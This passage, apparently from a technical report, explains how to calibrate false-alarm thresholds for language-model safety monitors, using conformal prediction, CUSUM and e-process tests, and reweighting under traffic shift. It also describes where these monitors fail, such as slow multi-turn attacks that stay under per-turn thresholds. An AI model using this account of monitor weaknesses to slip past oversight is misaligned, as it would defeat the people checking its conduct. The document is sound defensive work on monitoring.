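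A common recommendation is to use about 1,000 calibration cases. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) calls that number sufficient for most purposes, but its example has a 10% error budget, for which the actual rate typically falls between 8% and 12%. The relative error depends roughly on how many scores lie above the threshold. With 1,000 cases, that is about 100 scores for a 10% budget but only about ten for a 1% budget, so a provider with a 1% budget needs around 10,000 cases for the same relative precision. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) demonstrates on artificial data that with only 100 cases, the average rate is a poor guide to the rate a provider will get.

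### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

A provider can instead ask for a threshold that is very likely to be within budget, given the one calibration set it has. Let δ be the risk it accepts of being over budget, say 5%, and let c be the unknown score that exactly a fraction α of harmless traffic exceeds. The r-th largest calibration score is too low a threshold if it falls below c, which happens when fewer than r of the calibration scores are above c. Each independent case has a chance α of being above c, so the number that are follows a binomial distribution, and

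Pr(actual rate > α) = Pr(Binomial(n, α) ≤ r − 1).

The provider uses the largest r for which this probability is at most δ. With 999 cases and a 1% budget, the probability is 2.9% for r = 5 and 6.7% for r = 6. The threshold is therefore the fifth-largest score, with four scores above it instead of nine.

Tong and colleagues propose this rule, though they count the scores from the bottom. They compared it with two alternatives on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 cases drawn from two normal distributions. Choosing the lowest threshold with at most 5% false alarms in the sample kept the true rate within 5% in only about half the datasets, and cross-validation did no better. Their rule kept the true rate within 5% in at least 95% of them. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, derives the same binomial formula for conformal prediction and connects it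 to the much older statistical theory of tolerance regions.

The table compares the two guarantees for a 1% budget, assuming independent cases and no ties.

| Harmless calibration cases | Scores allowed above the threshold, average guarantee | Actual false alarm rate, nine times in ten | Scores allowed above the threshold, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 0.05% to 3.0% | No valid threshold |
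| 299 | 2 | 0.3% to 2.1% | 0 |
| 999 | 9 | 0.5% to 1.6% | 4 |
| 9,999 | 99 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 83 |

With the extra confidence, the monitor catches fewer attacks. In the invented example, a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate over all harmless users catches 73% of attacks. Setting the threshold at the fifth-largest of 999 scores lowers the expected false alarm rate to 0.5%, and a threshold with that rate catches only 62%. With 9,999 cases, the provider could have the same confidence and catch about 70%.

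*SwarmReconGuard*, which detects network scanning, shows how much the choice matters in a small sample. It sets its threshold at the third-highest of 299 scores. This keeps the false alarm rate to 1% on average, but if the streams are independent, the actual rate has about a 42% chance of exceeding 1%. Using the highest score would cut that chance to just under 5%.

The choice of guarantee depends on how long the threshold will stay in place. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which sets thresholds on safety signals as a model writes, offers both guarantees. A provider that calibrates once and keeps the threshold for a year has good reason to accept the drawbacks of the 95% guarantee. A provider that draws a fresh calibration set every month will have a yearly false alarm rate close to the average anyway, because the high and low months tend to cancel out. The 95% guarantee is also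 weaker for that provider than it seems, since a 5% risk each month means a 46% chance of going over budget in at least one month of the year.

### How many harmless cases a budget needs

The strictest threshold available from a calibration set is its highest score. If even that is too likely to be over budget, the provider has too few cases. The highest score falls below c when all n cases do, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Setting this to at most δ and taking logarithms gives

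n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 harmless cases. The minimum rises to 299 for a 1% rate and 2,995 for 0.1%. A guarantee that holds only on average requires at least 19, 99 and 999 cases, respectively.

Gao applied the 95% rule to activation monitors and found that the number of calibration cases can fall short of the minimum in practice. One experiment, with an agent that operated business software, had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration. Even a 10% false alarm budget requires 29, so the monitor had no valid threshold and never raised an alarm. Gao rightly does not count the resulting false alarm rate of zero as a success.

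A calibration set that barely meets the minimum size leaves most of the false alarm budget unused. In another of Gao's experiments, on detecting high-stakes requests, 69 harmless cases were enough for a 5% budget, but only with the threshold at the highest score among them. The activation monitor then flagged 1% of harmless test inputs and caught half of the high-stakes ones. It might have caught more if a larger calibration set had allowed a lower threshold.

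Some papers use a simpler bound that needs far more data. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the observed distribution of a sample can stray from the true one at any point. Chen and colleagues use it in an appendix to propose a threshold for their safe-data detectors, although they did not calibrate one in their experiments. If the threshold has a false alarm rate of about q in a sample of n, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true rate is at most

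q + √(log(2/δ) / (2n)).

For 999 cases and 95% confidence, the square-root term in the simpler bound is 4.3 percentage points. Setting the threshold at the tenth-largest score gives an observed false alarm rate of about 1%, so this bound guarantees only that the true rate is at most 5.3%. The exact binomial calculation guarantees at most 1.6% for the same threshold. Certifying a 1% budget at all takes more than 18,400 cases with the simpler bound and 299 with the exact calculation.

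The inequality is so loose here because it allows the same margin everywhere in the distribution. That margin is reasonable near the median, where a sample of 999 can easily be off by a few percentage points, but the typical sampling error in the top 1% is only about 0.3 points. Vovk gives a similar bound for conformal prediction, based on Hoeffding's inequality, and calls it "somewhat crude" compared with the binomial version.

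The inequality's wide margin holds for every threshold at once, so the provider can choose any threshold after looking at the calibration scores. Under the binomial rule, it must fix the budget and confidence before looking. The freedom to choose afterwards is seldom worth a sixtyfold increase in data, so a provider with a fixed budget should use the binomial rule.

### When many scores are equal

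The rank argument applies when no two scores are equal. With ties, the guarantee still holds if the monitor raises an alarm only for scores strictly above the threshold, but the false alarm rate can fall far below the budget. Suppose that 30 of 999 harmless conversations share the highest possible score. With a 1% budget, the threshold is that score, so the monitor never raises an alarm. If it also raised alarms for scores equal to the threshold, it would flag about 3% of harmless conversations, three times the budget, and no deterministic threshold gives a rate between these two.

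A probe's raw scores rarely include many ties unless someone rounds them. But many providers use a language model as the second check after an activation monitor, and a language model asked for a probability often gives one of a few round numbers, so its scores often tie.

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, October 2026) measured the harm done by tied scores. It studied classifiers that read the text of emails, not activation monitors, but the calibration method is the same. The researchers collected 39,935 public emails and set aside 2,000 legitimate ones for calibration. The test set had 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 that were phishing or spam. Three classifiers scored the emails. One was BERT, a small language model that the researchers had trained for the task. The other two were Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, general models from earlier generations, which they only asked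 for a probability. BERT gave 1,176 different scores, Claude gave 11 and GPT-4o gave 10.

For each classifier, the researchers compared a conformal threshold with an ordinary one they tuned on separate validation emails. The target false alarm rate was 1% for both.

| Classifier | False alarms, tuned threshold | Detection, tuned threshold | False alarms, conformal threshold | Detection, conformal threshold |
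|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal thresholds all kept the false alarm rate within budget. This barely reduced BERT's detection rate, because its scores are fine-grained. GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 0.887 to 0.564, because lowering the threshold to the next score it gave would have put the false alarm rate over 1%. Bista and colleagues conclude that nobody should use GPT-4o's scores in this form with a 1% budget. They also tried two standard methods of recalibrating probabilities, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, but these changed none of the figures for Claude or GPT-4o because neither method can separate emails with the same score.

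However, the comparison probably overstates the benefit of conformal prediction. A threshold that flags 4% of legitimate test emails should have flagged about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, but the target allowed only 17. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap. More likely, the tuned threshold equaled a score shared by many emails, and the rule flagged all of them. If so, handling ties strictly would have removed most of the excess false alarms without any conformal correction.

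Bista and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they let GPT-4o answer with some randomness and averaged three answers per email. This raised the number of different scores from 33 to 105 and detection from 28.5% to 73.2%, with false alarms still at about 0.5%. They also broke ties at random, flagging just enough of a tied group to use up the false alarm budget. That raised GPT-4o's detection to 80%, but 17.2% of all decisions depended on a random number. It would be hard to explain to a user why the monitor blocked a message and let an identical one through. Averaging takes more compute but is the better remedy, provided it is in place before calibration.

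The conformal calculation also makes it easy to set several thresholds at once. For a new score s, ConformalGuard computes

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1),

and a harmless email has at most a 1% chance of a p of 0.01 or less. Emails with p above 0.10 pass, those between 0.01 and 0.10 go to an analyst, those between 0.005 and 0.01 go to a specialist, and the system blocks the rest in a way that staff can undo. The milder the intervention, the larger its budget, as the expected-cost rule would also recommend.

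### Groups, dependence and missed attacks

All these guarantees are marginal, meaning that they bound the average false alarm rate over all harmless users. The rate for a particular group may be much higher. Vovk gives the example of a method with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women. In the invented example, a threshold of 2.56 gives a false alarm rate of exactly 1% over all harmless conversations, but it flags 0.5% of ordinary users and 10% of emotional ones, who receive half of the false alarms. More calibration data would make the provider more certain of the average rate but would not reduce the difference between the groups.

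No method can extend the guarantee to every individual conversation and remain useful. Almost any text could come from a harmless user, such as a novelist or a security researcher. If a monitor must have at most a 1% chance of a false alarm on each possible text, it can flag no text, even a real attack, more than 1% of the time. Vovk and later Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024) prove a general version of this result for conformal prediction. A guarantee for each of a few large groups is possible, but each group needs its own calibration set.

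The average guarantee requires exchangeable cases, while the 95% guarantee requires independent ones. Suppose a provider has a pool of conversations from only 50 users and picks 999 of them at random for calibration. Another random conversation from the pool is exchangeable with those 999, so the average guarantee covers it. But conversations from the same user tend to have similar scores, so the binomial formula no longer holds. Neither guarantee covers a user outside the pool.

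If harmless traffic changes after calibration, the false alarm rate can exceed the budget. Bista and colleagues bound the rate by α + ε, where α is the budget and ε is the total variation distance between the old and new traffic, meaning the largest change in the probability of any event. With a 1% budget, a shift of two percentage points could raise the rate to 3%. When they calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one archive and tested it on legitimate emails from another, the false alarm rate was 2.1%, about twice the budget.

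A provider can test whether the assumption has failed by counting later false alarms. Gao measured a false alarm rate of 18.7% against a 10% budget, with 14 alarms in 75 harmless test cases. If those cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration set, the chance of 14 or more alarms would have been under 0.2%, so the excess came from a change in the cases and not from an error in the certificate's arithmetic.

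The guarantee does not cover how many attacks a monitor catches. A monitor that flagged 1% of conversations at random would meet a 1% limit on false alarms and catch 1% of attacks. Gao's monitor that caught none of 38 unsafe cases had a valid certificate, based on 100 harmless cases, that its false alarm rate was below 5%. To estimate how many attacks a threshold catches, the provider needs examples of attacks, and the estimate applies only to attacks like those.

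## Setting an alarm over a whole conversation

A monitor that reads activations can score every turn of a conversation, but the thresholds described so far are set for one score per case. Each extra turn is another chance for a false alarm on a harmless user. It also gives the monitor more evidence, since an attack that looks only mildly suspicious at each turn may stand out over ten. Attacks spread over several turns can be hard to catch. DeepMind's probe for Gemini missed 26% of them, but under 9% of short attacks.

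### How false alarms add up

As Gao describes, false alarm rates compound over turns. If each turn independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 14% over 15 turns, 39% over 50 and 63% over 100. If each of the million daily conversations in the invented example had 15 such turns, false alarms would interrupt about 140,000 of them instead of the 10,000 expected from a 1% rate per conversation.

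The simplest fix is to apply the conformal rule to the highest score in each harmless conversation. A new conversation sets off an alarm at some turn exactly when its highest score is above the threshold, so the guarantee covers the whole conversation, no matter how the turns depend on each other.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* applies this method to activations from a robot's model. At every step, a probe scores how likely the robot's attempt is to fail, and the researchers set the alarm threshold using the highest score from each successful attempt. With 80 successful attempts and a 10% false-alarm limit, the threshold is the eighth-highest of these maximums, and the chance of a false alarm during a new successful attempt is 8 in 81, or 9.9%.

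The calibration sets in their main test had between 66 and 90 successful attempts. With a 10% budget, the false alarm rate on familiar tasks averaged 9.3% over 14 runs, but only 57% of the runs stayed within 10%. The researchers count this against the method, although a guarantee on the average ensures little about individual runs. On tasks missing from the calibration set, the average rate rose to 15.6% with a 10% budget and 37% with a 20% budget.

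Calibrating on the maximum raises the threshold, which makes slow attacks hard to catch. If the scores of harmless turns are independent and normally distributed, a 1% false alarm rate per 15-turn conversation requires a threshold 3.21 standard deviations above the mean, instead of 2.33 for a single turn. An attack whose scores average one standard deviation above the harmless mean at every turn has only a 19% chance of crossing that threshold in 15 turns. A monitor that summed the 15 scores and used a threshold set for the total would catch 94% of such attacks at the same false alarm rate. But it would have to wait until turn 15, when the attacker may already have what they wanted.

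With a single threshold, false alarms are also more likely in long conversations than in short ones. At a threshold of 3.21, a harmless conversation has a 0.3% chance of a false alarm if it lasts 5 turns and a 3.9% chance if it lasts 60. The guarantee applies to the average over the mix of lengths in the calibration set, so people who talk to the model for hours get a disproportionate share of the false alarms.

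### Control charts

Factory engineers faced a similar problem when they had to notice that a machine was slowly going wrong without stopping it at every odd measurement. In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs invented the control chart, which plots each measurement against limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the mean during normal operation. A safety monitor needs only the upper limit.

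Engineers judge such a chart by its average run length, the average number of measurements before a false alarm. If harmless scores are normally distributed, each has a 0.135% chance of being more than three standard deviations above the mean. If the turns are also independent, the average run length is 1/0.00135, or 741 turns. But because the chart tests each score separately, a score that stays one standard deviation above the mean never sets off an alarm. If the scores vary around that level instead, the first alarm comes after 44 turns on average.

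The exponentially weighted moving average, which S. W. Roberts introduced in 1959, gives recent scores the most weight:

z_t = λ · x_t + (1 − λ) · z_{t−1},

where x_t is the score at turn t, measured in standard deviations from the harmless mean, and λ is the weight on the newest score. With λ = 0.1, the average itself has a standard deviation of about 0.23 on harmless turns, so its three-sigma limit is 0.69. Starting from zero, a steady score of 1 exceeds that limit at turn 12.

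E. S. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, of 1954 adds up the excess over an allowance k and never lets the total fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k).

The monitor raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h. With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4, a steady score of 1 adds 0.5 per turn, so the sum reaches 4 at turn 8 and exceeds it at turn 9, setting off the alarm. Harmless scores average zero, which is below the allowance, so they tend to lower the sum. The sum resets at zero, so a long harmless opening can't push it below zero and hide a later attack.

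This CUSUM has an average run length of about 340 turns. Raising its limit to about 4.8 would match the three-sigma chart's 741 turns, and the CUSUM would still detect a shift of one standard deviation in about 10 turns on average, compared with 44 for the three-sigma chart. The three-sigma chart is better at catching a single blatant request. If the score for one turn averages four standard deviations above normal, the three-sigma chart catches it 84% of the time, while a CUSUM starting from zero with the higher limit catches it only about 10% of the time. A provider that expects both kinds of attack can run both charts and divide its false alarm budget between them.

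The CUSUM also has a theoretical justification. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write it as

M_t = L_t · max(M_{t−1}, 1),

where L_t is the likelihood ratio of the score at turn t. For two normal distributions one standard deviation apart, the logarithm of L_t is x_t − 0.5, so taking logarithms gives Page's sum with an allowance of 0.5. When both distributions are known and the scores are independent, no other rule with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay.

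Accumulating evidence could help separate emotional users from adversaries. Suppose each turn in the invented example has its own independent score, with the same means and spread as before. With an allowance of 0.5, an emotional user's sum rises by an average of 0.79 per turn and passes 4 after about six turns. With an allowance of 2.23, halfway between the means for emotional users and adversaries, an emotional user's sum tends to fall by 0.94 per turn, while an adversary's tends to rise by 0.94. The monitor then catches the adversary after about five turns, and false alarms on emotional users are thousands of turns apart. No threshold on a single score could separate the two groups so well, but the gain depends entirely on each turn providing independent evidence.

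### When scores are not normal or independent

The three-sigma limit's low false alarm rate depends on scores being normally distributed. For an arbitrary distribution, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that a score is three standard deviations or more above the mean at most 1/(1 + 3²), or 10%, of the time, which is 74 times the rate for a normal distribution. A distribution reaches this bound if a tenth of harmless turns score exactly three standard deviations above the mean and the rest score a third of a standard deviation below it. Over 15 independent turns, a 10% false alarm rate per turn would interrupt 79% of harmless conversations.

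Dependence between turns can be just as big a problem. A conversation about a bereavement may score higher than average throughout. If stable differences like this between conversations account for half of the variance in harmless scores, about 24% of harmless conversations have an average score above the allowance of 0.5. In those, the CUSUM keeps climbing and will set off an alarm if the conversation goes on long enough. The textbook run length of 340 turns assumes that scores are independent from turn to turn, so it doesn't apply to these conversations.

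The provider can still use a CUSUM if it sets the limit from data. It runs the CUSUM over each harmless calibration conversation, records the highest value the sum reaches, and applies the conformal rule to those peaks. The false alarm guarantee then requires only that the conversations be exchangeable. The assumptions of normality and independent turns are used only to choose the allowance. If they are a poor approximation, the monitor catches fewer attacks, but the false alarm guarantee still holds.

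### Betting against a harmless conversation

A different approach gives a guarantee at every turn without fixing the conversation's length in advance. It tracks the capital of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets at each turn that the conversation is not harmless. If the conversation is harmless, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected capital never exceeds 1, whatever rule the gambler uses to decide when to stop. Statisticians call this capital an e-process, and a large value is evidence that the conversation is not harmless.

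Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, for processes of this kind, the chance of the capital ever reaching c is at most 1/c. (If a gambler reaches c with probability p and stops there, the expected capital is at least p · c, which can't exceed 1.) A monitor that raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of doing so in a harmless conversation, however long it lasts.

If the provider knows the distributions of harmless and attack scores, it can multiply the capital by the likelihood ratio at each turn. But it can also construct a bet with much less information. For scores between 0 and 1, Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, use multipliers of the form

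1 + λ(x − m),

where m is the mean score without an attack and λ is the size of the bet. With m = 0.1 and λ = 2, a score of 0.5 multiplies the capital by 1.8, so a steady 0.5 takes it past 100 at turn 8. A score of 0.05 multiplies it by 0.9. The scores can have any distribution and the turns need not be independent. The bet requires only that a harmless score averages at most 0.1 at every turn, whatever came before.

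That requirement may still not hold for a distressed but harmless user. If the user scores 0.3 at every turn, the capital grows by a factor of 1.4 each time and passes 100 at turn 14. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers only users whose expected scores stay below m.

The gambler's capital also tends to shrink during harmless turns, which makes a later attack harder to detect. *E-detectors* solves this by starting a new gambler with a capital of 1 at every turn and adding up all the capital. With likelihood ratios, the total follows

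M_t = L_t · (M_{t−1} + 1),

a rule known as the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. In a harmless conversation, the expected total is at most the number of turns so far, because each gambler brought in 1. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches A, the average number of turns before a false alarm must therefore be at least A. Shin and colleagues prove this without assuming independent turns.

The same argument guarantees a minimum average run length for the CUSUM, but this bound can be very loose. The limit of 4 in the earlier example corresponds to e⁴, or about 55, on the likelihood-ratio scale, so the argument guarantees an average of only about 55 turns between false alarms. Under a normal distribution, the average is about 340. To guarantee an average of 741 turns, the provider would need a limit of 6.6 instead of 4.8, and detecting the one-standard-deviation shift would take about 14 turns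 instead of 10.

### Any false alarm, or time between false alarms

A provider can aim either to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm or to keep the average time between false alarms long. The table compares the rules on an invented conversation whose score is 0 until an attack begins and 1 afterward. The e-process and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure use the likelihood ratio for a shift of one standard deviation.

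| Rule (all figures invented) | Turns to catch an attack from turn 1 | Turns to catch an attack from turn 11 | False alarms on harmless users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma limit | Never | Never | 741 turns apart on average, if scores are normal and independent |
| CUSUM, limit 4 | 9 | 9 | About 340 turns apart on average, on the same assumptions |
| E-process, alarm at 100 | 10 | 20 | At most a 1% chance, however long the conversation |
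| Shiryaev–Roberts, alarm at 1,500 | 13 | 12 | At least 1,500 turns before a false alarm on average |

The e-process detects an attack almost as fast as the CUSUM when the attack starts on the first turn, but ten harmless turns before the attack double its detection delay. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids most of this added delay because it starts a new bet at every turn, and the newest bets have not lost money on the earlier harmless turns.

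An average run length doesn't rule out early false alarms. A rule that interrupts half of all harmless conversations at turn 1 and the rest at turn 1,999 has an average run length of 1,000. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure excludes such cases because its chance of a false alarm within the first m turns is at most m/A. Saha and Ramdas show this for their version of the procedure. With A = 1,500, the chance of a false alarm in the first 15 turns is at most 1%.

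Limiting the chance of any false alarm, however long the monitor runs, is a stricter target than limiting how often false alarms occur on average. A monitor can still start new gamblers under this target if their starting capital adds up to no more than 1. Later gamblers must then start with very little, so the delay in detecting an attack grows with the logarithm of the turn at which it begins. The chance of a false alarm per conversation is the more natural target for chat, where most conversations end after a limited number of turns. The average time between false alarms suits an agent that works for days without a clear end.

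### Testing exchangeability itself

Conformal test martingales are e-processes that don't require a known distribution or a limit on the mean. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) use them in *Retrain or not retrain* to decide when a prediction model needs retraining. For each new score, they compute a p-value by dividing its rank among all the scores so far by the number of scores, breaking ties at random. If the cases are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

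A gambler can then bet that the p-values will be low, which happens when new scores are unusually high. One of their bets multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p. A p-value of 0.02 gives a factor of 1.48 and one of 0.9 gives 0.6, while the average over all p-values is exactly 1. The gambler must bet on the p-values alone. *Betting on Moments* notes that under exchangeability, a martingale that uses the full data can never move from its starting value, so it could never detect anything. (*Betting on Moments* (2026) is a paper on more flexible bets of this kind.)

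Vovk and colleagues tested their method by training models to predict the quality of white wines and then switching to red ones. With the alarm set at 100, the median delay ranged from 29 to 720 red wines, depending on the model and the score. Few conversations have that many turns. The simple bet above would take 12 turns to reach 100 even if every score were as suspicious as possible.

Turns within a harmless conversation are also rarely exchangeable, since people change the subject or become upset halfway through. A test of exchangeability would raise an alarm for these changes too. The test is better suited to a stream of whole conversations, where an alarm means that the provider's traffic no longer resembles its calibration set. Even there, exchangeability is only an assumption, and *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) questions how useful it is when the scores come from a model that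 keeps adapting during the test.

### One threshold against sequential tests

More complex rules do not always work better in practice. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (July 2026), Mona Schirmer and colleagues compared a single calibrated threshold with two sequential tests. With the single threshold, the monitor raised an alarm at the first step whose score crossed it. The researchers calibrated this threshold on whole sequences, once for the average guarantee and once for the high-confidence one.

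Both sequential tests come from e-valuator, an earlier method that estimates how many times more likely the scores so far are in a failed sequence than in a successful one. One test raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α, a threshold based on Ville's inequality. The other sets its threshold using the highest ratio from each successful calibration sequence.

The researchers tested all four monitors on three datasets. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the monitors had to detect when Claude Haiku 4.5 or the much weaker Mistral-7B was producing a wrong solution. Anthropic's red-teaming data contains multi-turn conversations in which people tried to get harmful output from a model. FineHarm consists of single exchanges, which the monitors checked token by token. The scores came from separate models that read the text, so the experiments test the alarm rules but not activation probes.

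On MATH, the sequential tests generally caught more wrong solutions, but the single threshold caught them earlier, after about half of the solution. The version of e-valuator with a calibrated maximum detected the most harmful conversations in the red-teaming data, while the single threshold detected the most on FineHarm. The single threshold raised its alarms earlier on both datasets. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that it is competitive with the more complex tests, which is fair, although their measure of delay favours it somewhat. They averaged the delay only over the failures that each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches difficult cases late has a longer average delay than if it had missed them.

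False alarms stayed within budget except on Mistral's solutions, where the version of e-valuator that relies on Ville's inequality exceeded targets of 5% and 10%. Ville's inequality applies to the true likelihood ratio, but the monitor used an estimate from classifiers. If that estimate is too high for harmless sequences, the guarantee no longer holds. Calibrating on the maximum corrects for this.

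The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of rule. On FineHarm, where the scoring model had trained on the same kind of data, the monitors detected almost all harmful outputs. On the red-teaming data, with a general-purpose safety classifier, none detected more than 80%. For Mistral's mathematics, the researchers replaced the external score with Mistral's own word probabilities, which take almost no computation. At an allowed false alarm rate of about 30%, detection fell from over 90% to around 50% for all four monitors.

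A provider should therefore start with a single threshold on the maximum and add a CUSUM or a sequential test only if it catches more attacks at the same false alarm rate per conversation. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* also points out that a fixed threshold doesn't account for scores that normally rise or fall during a conversation. If harmless scores tend to rise, a threshold that changes from turn to turn might do better, as long as the provider calibrates the thresholds for all turns together.

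### CUSUM rules on new models

A rule tuned on one model may fail on another. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested CUSUM and other charts on 100-turn dialogues in which models kept track of budgets, stocks and schedules, and every turn had an exact answer. The charts monitored answer quality, not safety, but the task was similar because they had to detect a lasting change within one conversation without raising false alarms in stable ones.

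Şenol developed the rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. For each model, the questions changed in difficulty in 18 dialogues and did not in 12. A CUSUM on the average accuracy over 20 turns detected 6 of the 18 changes with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. Another rule, which used a measure of logical coherence, signalled in 11 of the changing dialogues with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but also in 6 of the 12 stable dialogues with Llama and 3 of 12 with Gemma.

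The monitor failed partly because it averaged 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some of the changes came at turn 34. Şenol later tried a CUSUM on the unsmoothed values, using the first 30 turns of each dialogue as the baseline. With the threshold from GPT-4o-mini, this version detected 14 of 18 changes with Llama but raised false alarms in 3 of the 12 stable dialogues, compared with none for GPT-4o-mini.

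Using the opening turns as a baseline works only if nothing is wrong during those turns. When the context included the full dialogue, with the models' own earlier answers, accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within roughly 20 turns, even when the questions stayed easy, so the baseline included the decline. In the same way, a safety monitor's baseline would include any attack that starts at turn 1, so the monitor needs a baseline from other conversations.

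A single conversation also provides limited evidence of a change. In Şenol's simulations, the charts reached 80% detection within 33 turns only if accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points, while the real changes were between 10 and 30 points. A right or wrong answer carries less information than a detailed score, so a good activation probe may need fewer turns. Combining six dialogues lowered the detectable drop to 20 points, and combining 18 lowered it to 10. With six dialogues combined, a CUSUM detected all three kinds of change in both new models. But an alarm from combined dialogues only indicates that something has changed across them, so the provider still has to find out which conversation to interrupt.

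## Adjusting the threshold as users change

In a public chat service, new harmless conversations soon stop resembling the calibration set, because exam season, a natural disaster or a new group of customers changes who writes and what they write about. Few providers would claim that their conversations are exchangeable, which would mean that nobody could tell last month's from this month's. A provider that already knows the exchangeability assumption is false has good reason to choose a method that allows for change. Waiting for a statistical test to detect the change can be slow, as the wine experiment by Vovk and colleagues showed.

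In the invented example, a threshold of 2.56 flags 1% of harmless conversations. Suppose emotional users' share of harmless traffic rises from 5% to 50% after a disaster. The same threshold then flags 5.4%, or about 54,000 conversations a day instead of 10,000, even though the distribution of scores within each group hasn't changed.

### Reweighting the calibration set

If the provider knows how the mix has changed, it can make the old calibration set imitate the new traffic. In weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, each calibration case gets a weight

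w(x) = (how common cases like x are in new traffic) / (how common they were in the calibration set).

For the change in the invented example, an emotional conversation gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10 and an ordinary one 0.50/0.95 = 0.53. The threshold for a new conversation x is the lowest t for which

(weight of calibration cases scoring above t + w(x)) / (weight of all calibration cases + w(x)) ≤ α.

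With equal weights, this is the standard conformal rule. With unequal weights, the threshold also depends on the weight of the new conversation. Suppose the calibration set has 950 ordinary and 50 emotional conversations, whose weights add up to 1,000. A new emotional conversation has weight 10, which brings the total to 1,010, so a 1% budget allows a weight of 10.1 above the threshold. The new conversation uses 10 of that, and the remaining 0.1 is too little for any calibration score to lie above the threshold. For a new ordinary conversation, which has a weight of about 0.53, up to 18 ordinary calibration scores may lie above the threshold, but no emotional ones.

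A few heavy cases therefore decide the threshold, which makes it less precise. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / 5,263, or about 190. The provider's 1,000 weighted conversations give only as much precision as about 190 unweighted ones, but a 1% budget with 95% confidence requires 299 even without weights.

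Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, aiming for ranges that contain the true value 90% of the time. When they changed the mix of test cases, the error rate of ordinary conformal prediction rose from 9.8% to 17.8%. With the correct weights, it fell to 9.2%. The results varied more between trials than they did without a shift, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size.

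Estimated weights worked as well as the correct ones. The researchers trained two classifiers to tell old cases from new ones and used p/(1 − p) as the weight, where p is a classifier's estimated probability that a case is new. This method needs no labels, which suits a chat provider. But even with only five measurements per wing section, one classifier gave some cases a probability of exactly 1, and so an infinite weight, and the researchers had to cap the probability. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a classifier might separate the old conversations from the new almost perfectly and produce useless weights.

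A provider can avoid this problem if a simple label accounts for the whole change. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the weights then depend only on how common each label is. Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the method with a shift like this between two groups. The provider would need to count emotional and ordinary users in the new traffic, but wouldn't need to know which of its alarms were false.

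The method assumes that only the mix of conversations changes, while each kind of conversation keeps its old distribution of scores. A model update breaks this assumption because the same conversation gets a different score. So does a new kind of conversation, since no weight can make up for cases missing from the calibration set.

### Bounding the effect of an unknown change

Often the provider can't say what has changed, only that recent conversations are a better guide than old ones. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, let it choose weights between 0 and 1 in advance, for example by the age of each case. The threshold is the lowest t for which

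(Σ wᵢ · Lᵢ(t) + B) / (Σ wᵢ + 1) ≤ α,

where the losses Lᵢ(t) and their maximum B are as in ordinary conformal risk control. If a false alarm counts as 1 and everything else as 0, the false alarm rate for the next harmless conversation is at most

α + Σ w̃ᵢ · dᵢ, with w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (Σ wⱼ + 1).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole sequence of cases and its distribution after case i is swapped with the new case. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change the distribution, so every dᵢ is zero and the usual guarantee holds.

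This bound holds for any kind of change, including a model update. But Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge that the distances are usually unknown. They are also large in the invented example, where the old and new distributions of harmless scores are 0.22 apart after the disaster. For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice that, or 0.43. If cases from before the disaster hold only a tenth of the total weight, the bound still adds 4.3 percentage points to a 1% budget. To estimate such distances precisely enough for a 1% budget, the provider would need a large sample of recent harmless scores, and it could simply calibrate on that sample instead.

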